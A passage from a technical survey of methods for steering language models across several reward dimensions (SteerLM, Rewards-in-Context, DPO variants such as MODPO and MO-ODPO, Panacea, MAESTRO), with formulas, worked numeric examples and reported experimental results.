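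Two rounds of SteerLM 2.0 raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score on MT-Bench, a test with complex multi-part instructions, from 8.17 to 8.28. Scores on three other tests stayed about the same or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues sampled responses for only one combination of attributes, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2. They didn't report whether the model followed requests for other combinations more closely, so the experiment suggests that SteerLM 2.0 improves answers but doesn't establish whether it helps with steering.

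### Rewards-in-Context

SteerLM users have to choose every score themselves. Someone who cares more about helpfulness than harmlessness may not know which scores to ask for. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lets the user give preference weights instead and converts them into target scores.

Training has an offline stage and an online stage. In the offline stage, reward models score the existing responses in a dataset. After each prompt, the researchers add a marker for each reward dimension and then the response's score on that dimension, standardized across the dataset and rounded to one decimal place. They then fine-tune the model on these labeled examples.

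Most responses in HH-RLHF have middling scores, so the dataset contains few examples of the best trade-offs, and the online stage generates more. Yang and colleagues asked the model for the maximum score on every dimension but one, with a random target on that one, and scored 20,000 of its answers. They discarded answers below the 70th percentile on every dimension and trained on the rest, along with original responses that passed the same filter. An answer can pass this filter by scoring well on a single dimension, which keeps one-sided answers available for users who want them.

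At inference, a rule turns the preference weights into targets. With $N$ dimensions, the target for dimension $i$ is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i \ge 1/N,\\ r_i^{\min} + N w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min}) & \text{if } w_i < 1/N,\end{cases}$$

where $r_i^{\min}$ and $r_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the training data. Any dimension with at least an equal share of the weight gets the maximum, and the others get less as their weights fall. The simpler alternative is a linear rule, $r_i^{\min} + w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min})$. The table compares them for invented ranges of −2 to 3 for helpfulness and −3 to 1 for harmlessness.

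| Preference weights (helpfulness/harmlessness) | Targets under the linear rule | Targets under the rule Yang and colleagues used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8/0.2 | 2.0 and −2.2 | 3.0 and −1.4 |
| 0.6/0.4 | 1.0 and −1.4 | 3.0 and 0.2 |
| 0.5/0.5 | 0.5 and −1.0 | 3.0 and 1.0 |
| 0.4/0.6 | 0.0 and −0.6 | 2.0 and 1.0 |
| 0.2/0.8 | −1.0 and 0.2 | 0.0 and 1.0 |

A user who cares equally about both qualities wants an answer that is as good as possible on both, but the linear rule sets each target score at the middle of its range, and a model trained to match its labels may well give a mediocre answer. The linear rule did worse in Yang and colleagues' tests. A smoother rule, which would set the targets at 1.5 and −0.2 for equal weights, did about as well as the one in the table.

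Both rules need each reward's range, and Lee and colleagues point out that SteerLM does too. Standardizing the scores doesn't remove this requirement, since two dimensions with the same average and standard deviation can have different extremes. Suppose one outlying response in the example scored 5 on harmlessness, and the developer took 5 as the maximum instead of 1. At preference weights of 0.6/0.4, the harmlessness target would rise from 0.2 to 3.4. The target in the prompt would then be higher than any normal response's score, even though the user gave harmlessness the smaller weight.

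Yang and colleagues compared Rewards-in-Context with multi-objective RLHF and with rewarded soups, Rame and colleagues' method of averaging the parameters of separately trained models. Rewards-in-Context reached better trade-offs than either method when helpfulness was paired with harmlessness or humor. Its training took 153 GPU hours with two online rounds, compared with 623 for rewarded soups and 1,477 for five runs of multi-objective RLHF. The reward models that labeled the training data also scored the results, so the trained model may have partly learned their quirks.

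### When no response has the requested scores

At equal preference weights, the rule sets both requested scores to their maximums, which usually come from different responses. In the example, the most helpful response might score 3.0 on helpfulness and −1.5 on harmlessness, while the most harmless one scores −0.5 and 1.0. If no response scored both 3.0 and 1.0, the training data contains no example of what that request should produce. The model may write a balanced answer, copy one of the extremes, or produce something worse than either.

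Yang and colleagues rely on the model to extrapolate sensibly. In a test with one reward, asking for higher scores produced higher scores, although the requested and actual scores were correlated, not equal. With several rewards, an ambitious target moves the model's scores in a certain direction, but they may fall well short of the target.

Whether the requested scores are attainable also depends on the prompt. A short answer to "What is the capital of France?" can be completely helpful. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, consider a request for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. They argue that SteerLM may respond unpredictably, because such a short summary may never be that helpful. Ranges taken from a whole dataset can't prevent this, since they reflect the best scores across all its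 prompts.

### Directional Preference Alignment

Wang, Lin and colleagues (a different group from the NVIDIA team behind HelpSteer) put a direction in the prompt instead of target scores. The direction represents a user's preference as a unit vector $\mathbf{v} = (v_1, \dots, v_k)$, a list of numbers whose squares sum to one. The model learns to maximize $v_1 r_1 + \dots + v_k r_k$, where $r_i$ is the response's score on attribute $i$. For helpfulness and verbosity, the vector (0.8, −0.6) adds 0.8 for each point of helpfulness and subtracts 0.6 for each point of verbosity.

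Three invented responses, scored from 0 to 100, show the effect.

| Response | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Total at (1, 0) | Total at (0.8, −0.6) | Total at (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 70 | 80 | 70 | 8.0 | −7.1 |
| Medium | 62 | 45 | 62 | 22.6 | 12.1 |
| Short | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20.0 | 14.2 |

The highest total moves from the long response to the medium one and then to the short one.

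Ordinary preference weights can't be negative, so the lowest weight a user can give verbosity is zero. That expresses indifference to length, and the model would still write long answers because they tend to get higher helpfulness scores. A negative component expresses a dislike of verbosity. A developer could get the same ranking by replacing verbosity with a brevity dimension, as Tsoi and Dönmez did when they trained toward lower verbosity. The vector (0.8, −0.6) then corresponds to preference weights of about 0.57 on helpfulness and 0.43 on brevity. The negative component is therefore convenient, because it lets one control work in both directions, but it doesn't make new trade-offs possible.

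The training alternates between two steps. In rejection sampling, the model writes 16 responses to a prompt for a given direction, a reward model scores them, and only the response with the highest total is kept. In fine-tuning, the model learns to produce that response from the prompt and the direction. Wang and colleagues drew five directions per prompt from the range between (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71), and repeated the process four times. Each round took about 60 GPU hours. About 15% of the fine-tuning data consisted of original responses, to limit forgetting. The first round needed a model that could already vary its answers, so they trained a SteerLM model.

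Every direction has a best response among the 16, so the training data never contains an impossible request. This removes the *Romeo and Juliet* problem, because (0.8, −0.6) stands for the best available compromise on that prompt, whatever its scores are. The model may still fail to find the compromise on a new prompt.

On 2,000 held-out prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model achieved better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than both SteerLM and a model trained with DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The reward model used in training scored the answers to these prompts. When GPT-4 Turbo judged answers on another benchmark, the new model still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO.

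The comparison with SteerLM doesn't isolate the benefit of using directions, because SteerLM learned only from existing responses, while the new method also learned from the best of many sampled ones. Wang and colleagues also set SteerLM's helpfulness target, for each verbosity target, to the highest helpfulness that any UltraFeedback response had reached at that verbosity, a level that is probably unattainable for many prompts.

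### Asking for a score and asking for a priority

The three methods differ in what the user provides and what the model reads.

| Method | The user provides | The prompt contains |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | target scores | target scores |
| Rewards-in-Context | preference weights | target scores |
| Directional Preference Alignment | a direction | the direction |

Unlike a priority, which describes how to choose between answers, a target score describes the answer itself. Suppose someone asks one question that needs a sentence and another that needs a page. A verbosity target of 1 means a short answer to both. With a direction such as (0.8, −0.6), where the weights are for helpfulness and verbosity, an answer can be longer if the added helpfulness outweighs the penalty for length.

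Target scores suit requests for a specific level. A game designer who wants a mildly rude character can ask for a toxicity of 3, while a priority for or against toxicity would push toward one end of the scale. But users can also set targets that make a response needlessly bad. If a user asks for 2 on two qualities, a model that follows the targets exactly will score 2 on each, even if it could have scored 3 on both. A priority with two positive components avoids this.

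Rewards-in-Context takes preference weights as input, but a rule converts them to target scores before they reach the model. The method therefore still has the problems of target scores, and whether its responses follow the weights depends on the conversion rule.

### Does Rewards-in-Context spread its trade-offs poorly?

*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes a poor spread of results to that rule, arguing that the method can't represent different trade-offs because any preference weight above $1/N$ produces the same maximum target. This overstates the problem with two dimensions. In the table of targets above, 0.8/0.2 and 0.6/0.4 both give a helpfulness target of 3.0, but their harmlessness targets differ. The objection is much stronger with three dimensions. Preference weights of 0.45/0.35/0.20 and 0.35/0.45/0.20 both give the maximum on the first two dimensions and 60%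 of the range on the third, so the model receives identical prompts for two users who rank the first two dimensions in opposite order.

ParetoHqD represents a preference as a line through the space of scores. The line starts at the ideal point, where every reward is at its maximum, and runs toward the point that the linear rule gives. In the earlier example with preference weights of 0.8/0.2, it runs from (3.0, 1.0) toward (2.0, −2.2), so helpfulness falls by 20% of its range for every 80% of its range that harmlessness falls. Gu and colleagues then go through two stages for each preference.

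- They set aside the responses on or near the dataset's Pareto front, pick the 100 closest to the line, and fine-tune a model on them.
- They generate new responses with three of the resulting models (one for each extreme and one for equal weights), again keep those near the front, and fine-tune further on the 50 closest to the line. This is meant to reduce overfitting to the first 100.

On helpfulness and harmlessness, ParetoHqD had the highest hypervolume of the six methods, 0.753, and Rewards-in-Context came second with 0.633. ParetoHqD took 56 GPU hours and Rewards-in-Context took 132. On summaries, Rewards-in-Context covered only a small part of the Pareto front, although Yang and colleagues had reported a clear advantage for it there. ParetoHqD has the drawback of fine-tuning a separate model for each preference, 11 in this test, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that storing them is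 a burden. Serving a user whose preference falls between two of these models requires another round of fine-tuning.

Gu and colleagues also counted "collapsed" responses, which repeated a short phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words. The rate was 42% for Rewards-in-Context and 7% for ParetoHqD. They attribute the difference to the weighted sum, which they say mixes conflicting examples, but their own experiments suggest that using a small, carefully chosen training set matters far more than how the method represents preferences. When they used only the first stage and picked the 100 examples by weighted sum, the rate was 6.7%, compared with 6.1% when they picked them by distance from the line. Fine-tuning on a much larger set ranked by weighted sum gave 36%.

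A study by He and colleagues compared Rewards-in-Context with multi-objective RLHF, rewarded soups and their own reinforcement learning method. They ranked the settings by the requested balance and by the balance of the resulting scores, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is 1 when the rankings match. Rewards-in-Context scored 0.91 for harmlessness and helpfulness and 0.78 for humor and helpfulness. A value of 0.78 means that about 11% of pairs of settings were in the wrong order, so a user who asked for relatively more humor would sometimes have received relatively less.

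For humor and helpfulness, the results of Rewards-in-Context were also closer together than those of He and colleagues' method, with an average distance between settings of 1.26 against 1.44. The distance was only 1.06 for multi-objective RLHF, which had fewer settings, and 1.01 for rewarded soups. This evidence suggests that Rewards-in-Context has a more serious problem with order than with spread, since its results were more spread out than those of both older methods but followed the requested order less reliably.

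## Learning trade-offs directly from pairwise comparisons

Supervised training on labeled responses needs a score for every response, but much preference data consists only of pairs in which a judge picked the better response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on these pairs, without RLHF's separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Later methods extended DPO to several reward dimensions.

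### DPO and the implicit reward

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, which is the reference model's probabilities multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the normalizing constant used in the rescaling. Nobody can compute it for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of the rejected response $y_l$ from that of the preferred response $y_w$:

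$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l) = \beta d, \qquad d = \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The log of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference model, multiplied by $\beta$, acts as an implicit reward. Let $d$ be this log-ratio for the preferred response $y_w$ minus the log-ratio for the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(\beta d) = 1/(1+e^{-\beta d})$, and DPO adjusts the policy to minimize $-\log \sigma(\beta d)$ over the dataset. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and the new policy makes $y_w$ a thousand times as likely as the reference model did and the rejected response a thousandth as likely. Then $d$ is 13.8, $\beta d$ is 1.38, and the implied probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ is 80%.

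### Adding a second dimension

Multi-Objective DPO (MODPO), the method that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same step to a weighted sum. Suppose we have comparisons for helpfulness, with reward $r_1$ and preference weight $w$, and a reward model for harmlessness, $r_2$, with preference weight $1-w$. The best policy for the weighted sum satisfies

$$w\,r_1 + (1-w)\,r_2 = \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

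Solving for the first reward gives

$$r_1 = \frac{1}{w}\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \beta \log Z(x) - (1-w)\,r_2\Big).$$

When we subtract the two responses, $Z(x)$ cancels again and leaves the MODPO logit, the number that goes into $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{1}{w}\big(\beta d - (1-w)\,m\big), \qquad m = r_2(x,y_w)-r_2(x,y_l).$$

Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(z)$. With $w = 0.5$, $\beta d = 1$ and $m = 0.6$, the logit $z$ is $(1-0.3)/0.5 = 1.4$, which gives a probability of about 0.80. With $w = 1$, the formula reduces to ordinary DPO.

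The margin $m$ changes how far the policy should move. If 80% of judges find $y_w$ more helpful, training should converge to $z = 1.39$, so $\beta d = 1.39w + (1-w)m$. The table gives $\beta d$ for a preferred response that is slightly more harmless than the rejected one ($m = 0.6$) and for one that is much more harmful ($m = -3$).

| Preference weight on helpfulness | $\beta d$ when $m = 0.6$ | $\beta d$ when $m = -3$ |
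|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | −2.12 |

In the last column, the policy favors the more helpful response at 0.8 and shifts toward the safer one at 0.5 and 0.2, although the judges rejected the safer one on helpfulness.

MODPO needs comparisons on only one dimension. The other rewards can come from separate datasets or public reward models. A developer with no comparisons can label pairs at random and put every reward into the margin. Tsoi and Dönmez trained toward shorter answers by reversing the sign of the margin, which reverses the preferred direction.

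Dividing by $w$ magnifies errors in the margin when $w$ is small. An error of 0.1 in the margin changes the logit by 0.1 at $w = 0.5$ and by 0.9 at $w = 0.1$. At $w = 0$ the formula is undefined, and developers use a DPO model trained on the second dimension instead. Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO's training accuracy followed a similar curve to DPO's, so the magnification does not necessarily make training unstable. The larger limitation is that $w$ is fixed during training, so each setting still needs its own model, even though MODPO removes the reinforcement learning loop.

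### The 2023 experiments

Zhou and colleagues first trained 7-billion-parameter models for helpfulness and harmlessness on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, at six preference weights from 0 to 1. They replaced the human labels with judgments from two public reward models, so that those models could fairly grade the results. MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF. It did better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is an easy strategy to learn through reinforcement learning. MODPO's lead grew with a stronger KL penalty, but its models also moved somewhat further from the reference model. MODPO again had the better front when the models were trained on the original human labels and judged by GPT models.

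In a second task, models answered questions from a supplied passage. MODPO beat multi-objective RLHF when overall quality was paired with relevance, factual accuracy or completeness, although the scores came from the reward models used in training. When overall quality had little weight, some models copied from the passage, which avoids factual errors and omissions.

Training one MODPO model took 4.0 GPU hours on the first task and 9.4 on the second, compared with 13.8 and 34.0 for multi-objective RLHF. At those rates, six settings of the first task would take about 24 GPU hours instead of 83. Tsoi and Dönmez repeated the safety experiment in 2026 on a related dataset, with one run per setting, and also found that average helpfulness rose and harmlessness fell as $w$ increased.

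### Putting the setting inside one model

Controllable Preference Optimization, a 2024 method by Guo and colleagues, trains a single model in the style of DPO and puts the requested scores in its prompt. Which response wins a pair can then depend on the request. If a user asks for a middling level of some quality, a response at that level can beat one that scores higher. The method has the advantages and problems of target scores. It also needs a score on every dimension for every training response. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) consider this a serious obstacle in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, because datasets for different dimensions rarely contain the same responses.

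Their own method, MO-ODPO, puts preference weights in the prompt and creates its comparisons during training. Each step works as follows.

1. Draw preference weights at random, rounded to one decimal place, and write them before the user's question, as in "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
2. Have the current policy write two responses to this prompt.
3. Score both responses on every dimension. The reward models see the question without the preference weights.
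4. Label the response with the higher weighted sum as preferred, and update the policy with the DPO loss.

Suppose one response scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, and the other scores 0.5 and 0.7. With preference weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the first response has the higher weighted sum, 0.70 to 0.54. With the weights swapped, the second does, 0.66 to 0.40. The policy can learn both results because the prompts differ. The label depends only on which sum is higher, so a narrow win produces the same label as a wide one, whereas MODPO's margin depends on the size of the difference.

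Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on two tasks. One was balancing helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF. The other was summarizing Reddit posts, where a quality reward gave higher scores to comprehensive summaries and a factuality reward gave higher scores to short ones. Across eleven preference weights, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewards-in-Context, rewarded soups and a model trained by reinforcement learning with the preference weights in its prompt. It did not dominate a version of rewarded soups whose models were trained with online DPO. That version reached the highest score on each single reward and had a very wide front, but its trade-offs between those extremes were worse.

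Those scores came from the reward models used in training, so Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses. A method won a comparison if it was better on one quality and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than the other methods', and its lead was smallest over the reinforcement learning model. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from training one model on many preference weights, which both methods do, and less from replacing reinforcement learning with DPO.

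One of their examples suggests that the steering can be mild. The prompt asked how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, MO-ODPO advised against it and listed the risks. With a weight of 0.2, it refused and warned of fines and prison. Gupta and colleagues present this as a good balance of the two qualities, and it may be the right behavior for such a request. But the reinforcement learning model's answers changed much more, from advice on writing a fake résumé to a plain refusal.

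### Which preference weights to train on

MO-ODPO draws its preference weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how even the weights tend to be. With two dimensions and $\alpha = 1$, all splits are equally likely, so one dimension gets at least 90% of the weight in 20% of draws. That share rises to 41% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and falls to about 6% at $\alpha = 2$.

The choice of $\alpha$ matters a great deal, and the best value was 1.0 for HH-RLHF but 0.7 for summaries. On HH-RLHF, a low $\alpha$ gave a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two, and a higher value made it more steerable. On summaries, a high $\alpha$ made the responses cluster around a single trade-off. Gupta and colleagues say that a suitable $\alpha$ easily avoids both failures, but finding it takes extra training runs, which reduces the savings from having only one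 model.

Training also has to last long enough for different settings to produce different results. After one pass through the summarization data, MO-ODPO already had higher rewards than Rewards-in-Context, but its results were similar across settings. Further passes increased the differences. Rewards-in-Context produced different results across settings early in training, but then stopped improving.

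### When the two dimensions disagree about a pair

Suppose response $a$ is more helpful than response $b$, and $b$ is more harmless. The simplest way to use both labels is to add the two DPO losses, multiplied by their preference weights. If $d$ measures how far the policy has moved toward $a$, the slope of the combined loss with respect to $\beta d$ is

$$\sigma(\beta d) - w.$$

Training stops when $\sigma(\beta d)$ equals $w$. With equal preference weights, this occurs at $\beta d = 0$, where the policy started, so the two labels cancel and the pair has no effect on the policy. If $a$ had won on both dimensions, the slope would be $\sigma(\beta d) - 1$, and training would keep moving the policy toward $a$.

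That second slope does not contain $w$, so under this loss, pairs on which the dimensions agree have the same effect at every setting of $w$. Only conflicting pairs make a model trained at $w = 0.8$ differ from one trained at $w = 0.2$. Removing the conflicting pairs should therefore improve the average result and make the models harder to tell apart.

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* reports an experiment that fits this prediction, although it used MODPO and averaged DPO models instead of the simple sum. The researchers used training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. More conflict lowered the front on both BeaverTails and HelpSteer, and at 90% the averaged models were barely better than the starting model. Less conflict generally narrowed the span.

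### Rewriting or filtering the conflicting pairs

In some datasets, conflicts are too common to discard; they make up 54% of the pairs in BeaverTails. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* instead adds a third response, $c$, meant to be better than both $a$ and $b$ on both dimensions. A mixture of models trained for the separate dimensions generates candidates, critiques them and revises them. A filter keeps a candidate only if the models' implicit rewards rank it above both originals on every dimension. Training then uses the preferences for $c$ over $a$ and $c$ over $b$, on which both dimensions agree.

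This raised the front on both datasets. Skipping the filter hurt more than skipping the revision, and the procedure did not help on pairs without a conflict. On BeaverTails, the new responses did not meet their definition. Outside reward models rated them more harmless than the originals but 0.4 points less helpful than the responses preferred for helpfulness.

In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) first filtered the UltraFeedback dataset. They then took a model already trained for harmlessness and trained it for helpfulness on three versions of the dataset.

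| Training pairs | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Only pairs where the dimensions agree | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| Only the remaining pairs | 43.1% | 74.1% |

Filtering protected harmlessness but lost most of the gain in helpfulness, perhaps because it left less data. Xu and colleagues therefore sampled eight new responses per prompt and added the original two. From the pairs in which one response scored higher on every dimension, they kept the pair with the widest reward gap. Ordinary DPO on a mixed dataset built this way gave 96.3% harmless answers and a helpfulness win rate of 77.0%. MO-ODPO reached 95.0% and 69.1%, and MODPO 69.4% and 75.0%. However, they compared each method at a single point, so the results show how good one compromise is but not whether a user can move away from it.

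As the number of dimensions grows, it becomes harder to find pairs in which one response is better on every dimension. If 15 dimensions were independent, only about one random pair in 16,000 would qualify. Real dimensions overlap, but when *STAGE* (2026) applied strict filtering with 15 dimensions, 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts yielded fewer than 2,000 usable examples. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that the surviving pairs are a biased sample that does not span the Pareto front.

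*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* also provides direct evidence against filtering. It compares two policies trained with the same number of labels, one of which could not use conflicting pairs. That policy had the lower average reward in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, though often by a small margin. The proposed reason is that a policy can't agree with both dimensions on a conflicting pair, so it can still learn from at least one of the labels. The experiment differs from that of Xu and colleagues in two ways that may explain the opposite result. It selected pairs by how much their labels would change the policy, and it used a training method from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) that combines the gradients of separate dimensions and is designed to handle conflicts. It also trained each policy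 for a single compromise between the dimensions.

A conditioned policy has less need for either remedy, because the setting in its prompt specifies which dimension should prevail. In MO-ODPO, each pair has one winner under the preference weights used to generate it. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) applies a similar idea to image generators. It gives the model the outcome of each comparison on every dimension, so the model can learn from a mixed result without contradictory training signals.

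## Training one model by reinforcement learning across many trade-offs

MO-ODPO trains a single model on many preference weights, but its training signal only records which of two responses has the higher weighted sum of rewards. Reinforcement learning can also use the size of the difference. As in MO-ODPO, the developer draws preference weights $\mathbf{w}$ from a distribution $p$, conditions the policy on them (through the prompt or the parameters), samples responses, and scores them on every reward dimension. The update then makes responses with a high weighted sum more likely under the same $\mathbf{w}$.

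Apart from the KL penalty, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\mathbf{w})}\big[\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}(x,y)\big].$$

Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 point above average on helpfulness and 1 point below average on harmlessness. With preference weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, its advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so training makes the answer more likely at those weights. Swapping the weights changes the advantage to −0.6, and training then makes the answer less likely.

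Lee and colleagues prove that a policy whose output doesn't depend on $\mathbf{w}$ is optimizing for the average preference weights, which are 0.5/0.5 under any symmetric distribution. A failed training run can therefore produce a model that strikes a reasonable compromise between the preferences but doesn't respond to changes in $\mathbf{w}$.

The same proof shows that the KL penalty is stronger relative to the reward in a shared model. A model trained only for helpfulness receives the whole helpfulness reward, while a shared model with two dimensions receives half of it on average, with the same $\beta$. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing $\beta$ by the number of dimensions. Their fronts improved when they did this, but they also loosened a second limit on divergence in those runs.

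### Conditioning through the prompt or the parameters

Writing the preference weights in the prompt requires no change to the model's architecture, but the model has to learn what the numbers mean during training. Another approach uses the preference weights to change the model's parameters, so each setting gives a slightly different model.

*Conditional Language Policy* (2024), or CLP, is a general framework for both. Its parameter version keeps several copies of selected parameters, averages them according to the preference weights, and trains them together on many settings of those weights. An alternative that takes less compute is to train one model per reward and combine the models afterwards. *CLP* proves that this can come close to the Pareto front when the best policies for each reward are aligned, and that it fails otherwise. In the hunting example, a model trained for helpfulness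 learns to give the plain list, and a model trained for harmlessness learns to decline. Neither was trained to give the list with legal advice, so combining them may not produce that response.

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the preference weights inside an adapter. For each layer with frozen parameters $W_0$, the model uses

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top + s\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,u_{k+j}v_{k+j}^\top .$$

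Each product $u v^\top$ is a learned pattern of changes to the layer, and the number in front sets its strength. The first $k$ strengths are learned and stay the same for every user. The other $m$ strengths are the user's preference weights, multiplied by a learned scale $s$. With preference weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the layer applies the first preference pattern four times as strongly as the second. Each layer needs its own scale because the learned strengths ranged from about 0.01 to 0.00001, so the raw preference weights would have been far too large in comparison.

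Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front under two assumptions: the model can reach the highest weighted sum at every setting, and it can represent every possible distribution over responses. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy. But the first assumes what a developer wants to find out, which is whether one model with a small adapter can be optimal at every setting. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring this by comparing the shared model at each setting with a model trained for that setting alone.

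He and colleagues put the preference weights in the prompt, as a marker and a number for each dimension. Their method, MOC, maximizes the weighted sum but also subtracts a penalty when the average rewards $\bar R_k$ are far from the requested weights:

$$\max\Big(0,\; \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(\bar R_k - w_k)^2 - \phi\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is the tolerated error. At each step, MOC computes how much to emphasize the weighted sum and how much the penalty, looking for an update that improves both. The penalty treats preference weights partly as target scores, and so has one of the problems of target scores. If a user requests 0.5/0.5 and the model averages 0.9 on both dimensions, the squared error is 0.16, and the penalty can apply although nobody would complain about the answers.

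In He and colleagues' tests, MOC had a hypervolume of 14.2 on humor and helpfulness, while Rewards-in-Context, multi-objective RLHF and rewarded soups all had between 6.1 and 6.8. Its lead on harmlessness and helpfulness was much smaller, 10.2 against 9.3 for the runner-up. On both pairs, the order of the scores matched the order of the preference weights perfectly. MOC trained on only eleven preference vectors, from 0/1 to 1/0 in steps of 0.1, but it also handled four random sets of unseen vectors. These all lay between trained settings, so the test covers only interpolation.

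In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly compared prompt and parameter conditioning on a related problem. They trained single models with an adjustable risk level, the fraction of worst responses that training tries to improve. A low level concentrates on rare, severe failures. They supplied the level through the prompt, the final layer or the attention parameters, which control how tokens influence each other. Both kinds of parameter conditioning beat the prompt. Attention did slightly better than the final layer and added only 1% to the parameter count. But the model had 70 million parameters, and a model that small may be poor at acting on a number in its prompt, so the result is weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

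### Which preference weights to train on

The distribution $p$ determines how often the model trains at each setting. A high average over $p$ can hide poor results at some settings. Suppose 10% of draws fall in a region where a high weighted sum is hard to reach, and training can produce either of two policies. The first has a weighted sum of 2.5 in the easy region and 0.5 in the hard one, for an average of 2.3. The second has 2.0 and 1.0, for an average of 1.9. Training selects the first policy, even though its weighted sum in the hard region is half that of the second.

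Extreme weightings become rarer as the number of dimensions grows. If all combinations of preference weights are equally likely, the chance that one of $M$ dimensions gets at least 90% of the weight is $M \times 0.1^{M-1}$. This is 20% for two dimensions, 3% for three and 0.05% for five. Panacea compensates by drawing extreme weightings more often.

No fixed distribution of weights worked well for every pair of objectives in Lee and colleagues' experiments. They trained the same policy on HH-RLHF with Dirichlet parameters of (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (5, 5). The (5, 5) distribution concentrates on balanced settings and gives one dimension at least 90% of the weight in only about one draw in 560. It was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humor and helpfulness, where its front collapsed and (0.5, 0.5) recovered a wider one. Gupta and colleagues had tuned the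 parameters by hand for each task. According to Lee and colleagues, *CLP* also found its prompt-conditioned baseline particularly sensitive to this choice.

### MAESTRO: shifting the distribution during training

In Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, the prompt begins with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each dimension and the user's question. MAESTRO adjusts the distribution of these splits as the model learns. Training starts with Dirichlet parameters of (1, 1), which make all splits equally likely, and alternates between two updates.

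To update the distribution, the researchers draw eight settings, generate a response for each, and compute its weighted sum $R_j$ from the softened ranks. They then change each Dirichlet parameter by

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta \hat g_i}, \qquad \hat g_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_j (R_j-b)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\alpha(\mathbf{w}_j)}{\partial \alpha_i},$$

where $B$ is the number of responses, $b$ is their average $R_j$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Settings with a below-average result become more likely. For example, at (1, 1) the derivative is $1 + \log w_i$. If a response at 0.9/0.1 scores 0.2 below average and nothing else contributes, $\hat g$ is −0.18 for the first dimension and 0.26 for the second. With $\eta = 0.1$, the parameters become 1.018 and 0.974, and the average weight on the first dimension rises from 50% to 51.1%. The shift is small, but it repeats at every iteration.

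To update the policy, the researchers draw 64 new settings from the changed distribution, one per prompt, and apply PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm. PPO estimates the score a response should receive and raises the probability of responses that score higher than the estimate. MAESTRO has a separate estimator for each dimension.

Lee and colleagues train on a distribution of settings because training only on the worst one would change the target abruptly whenever a different setting became the worst. One weakness is that MAESTRO treats the setting with the lowest weighted sum as the worst, rather than the one furthest below its achievable best. In the first section's table, the best possible weighted sum is 6 at 0.5/0.5 and 8 at either extreme. Even a perfect policy would score lowest at equal weights, so MAESTRO could keep shifting training toward a setting that has no room to improve.

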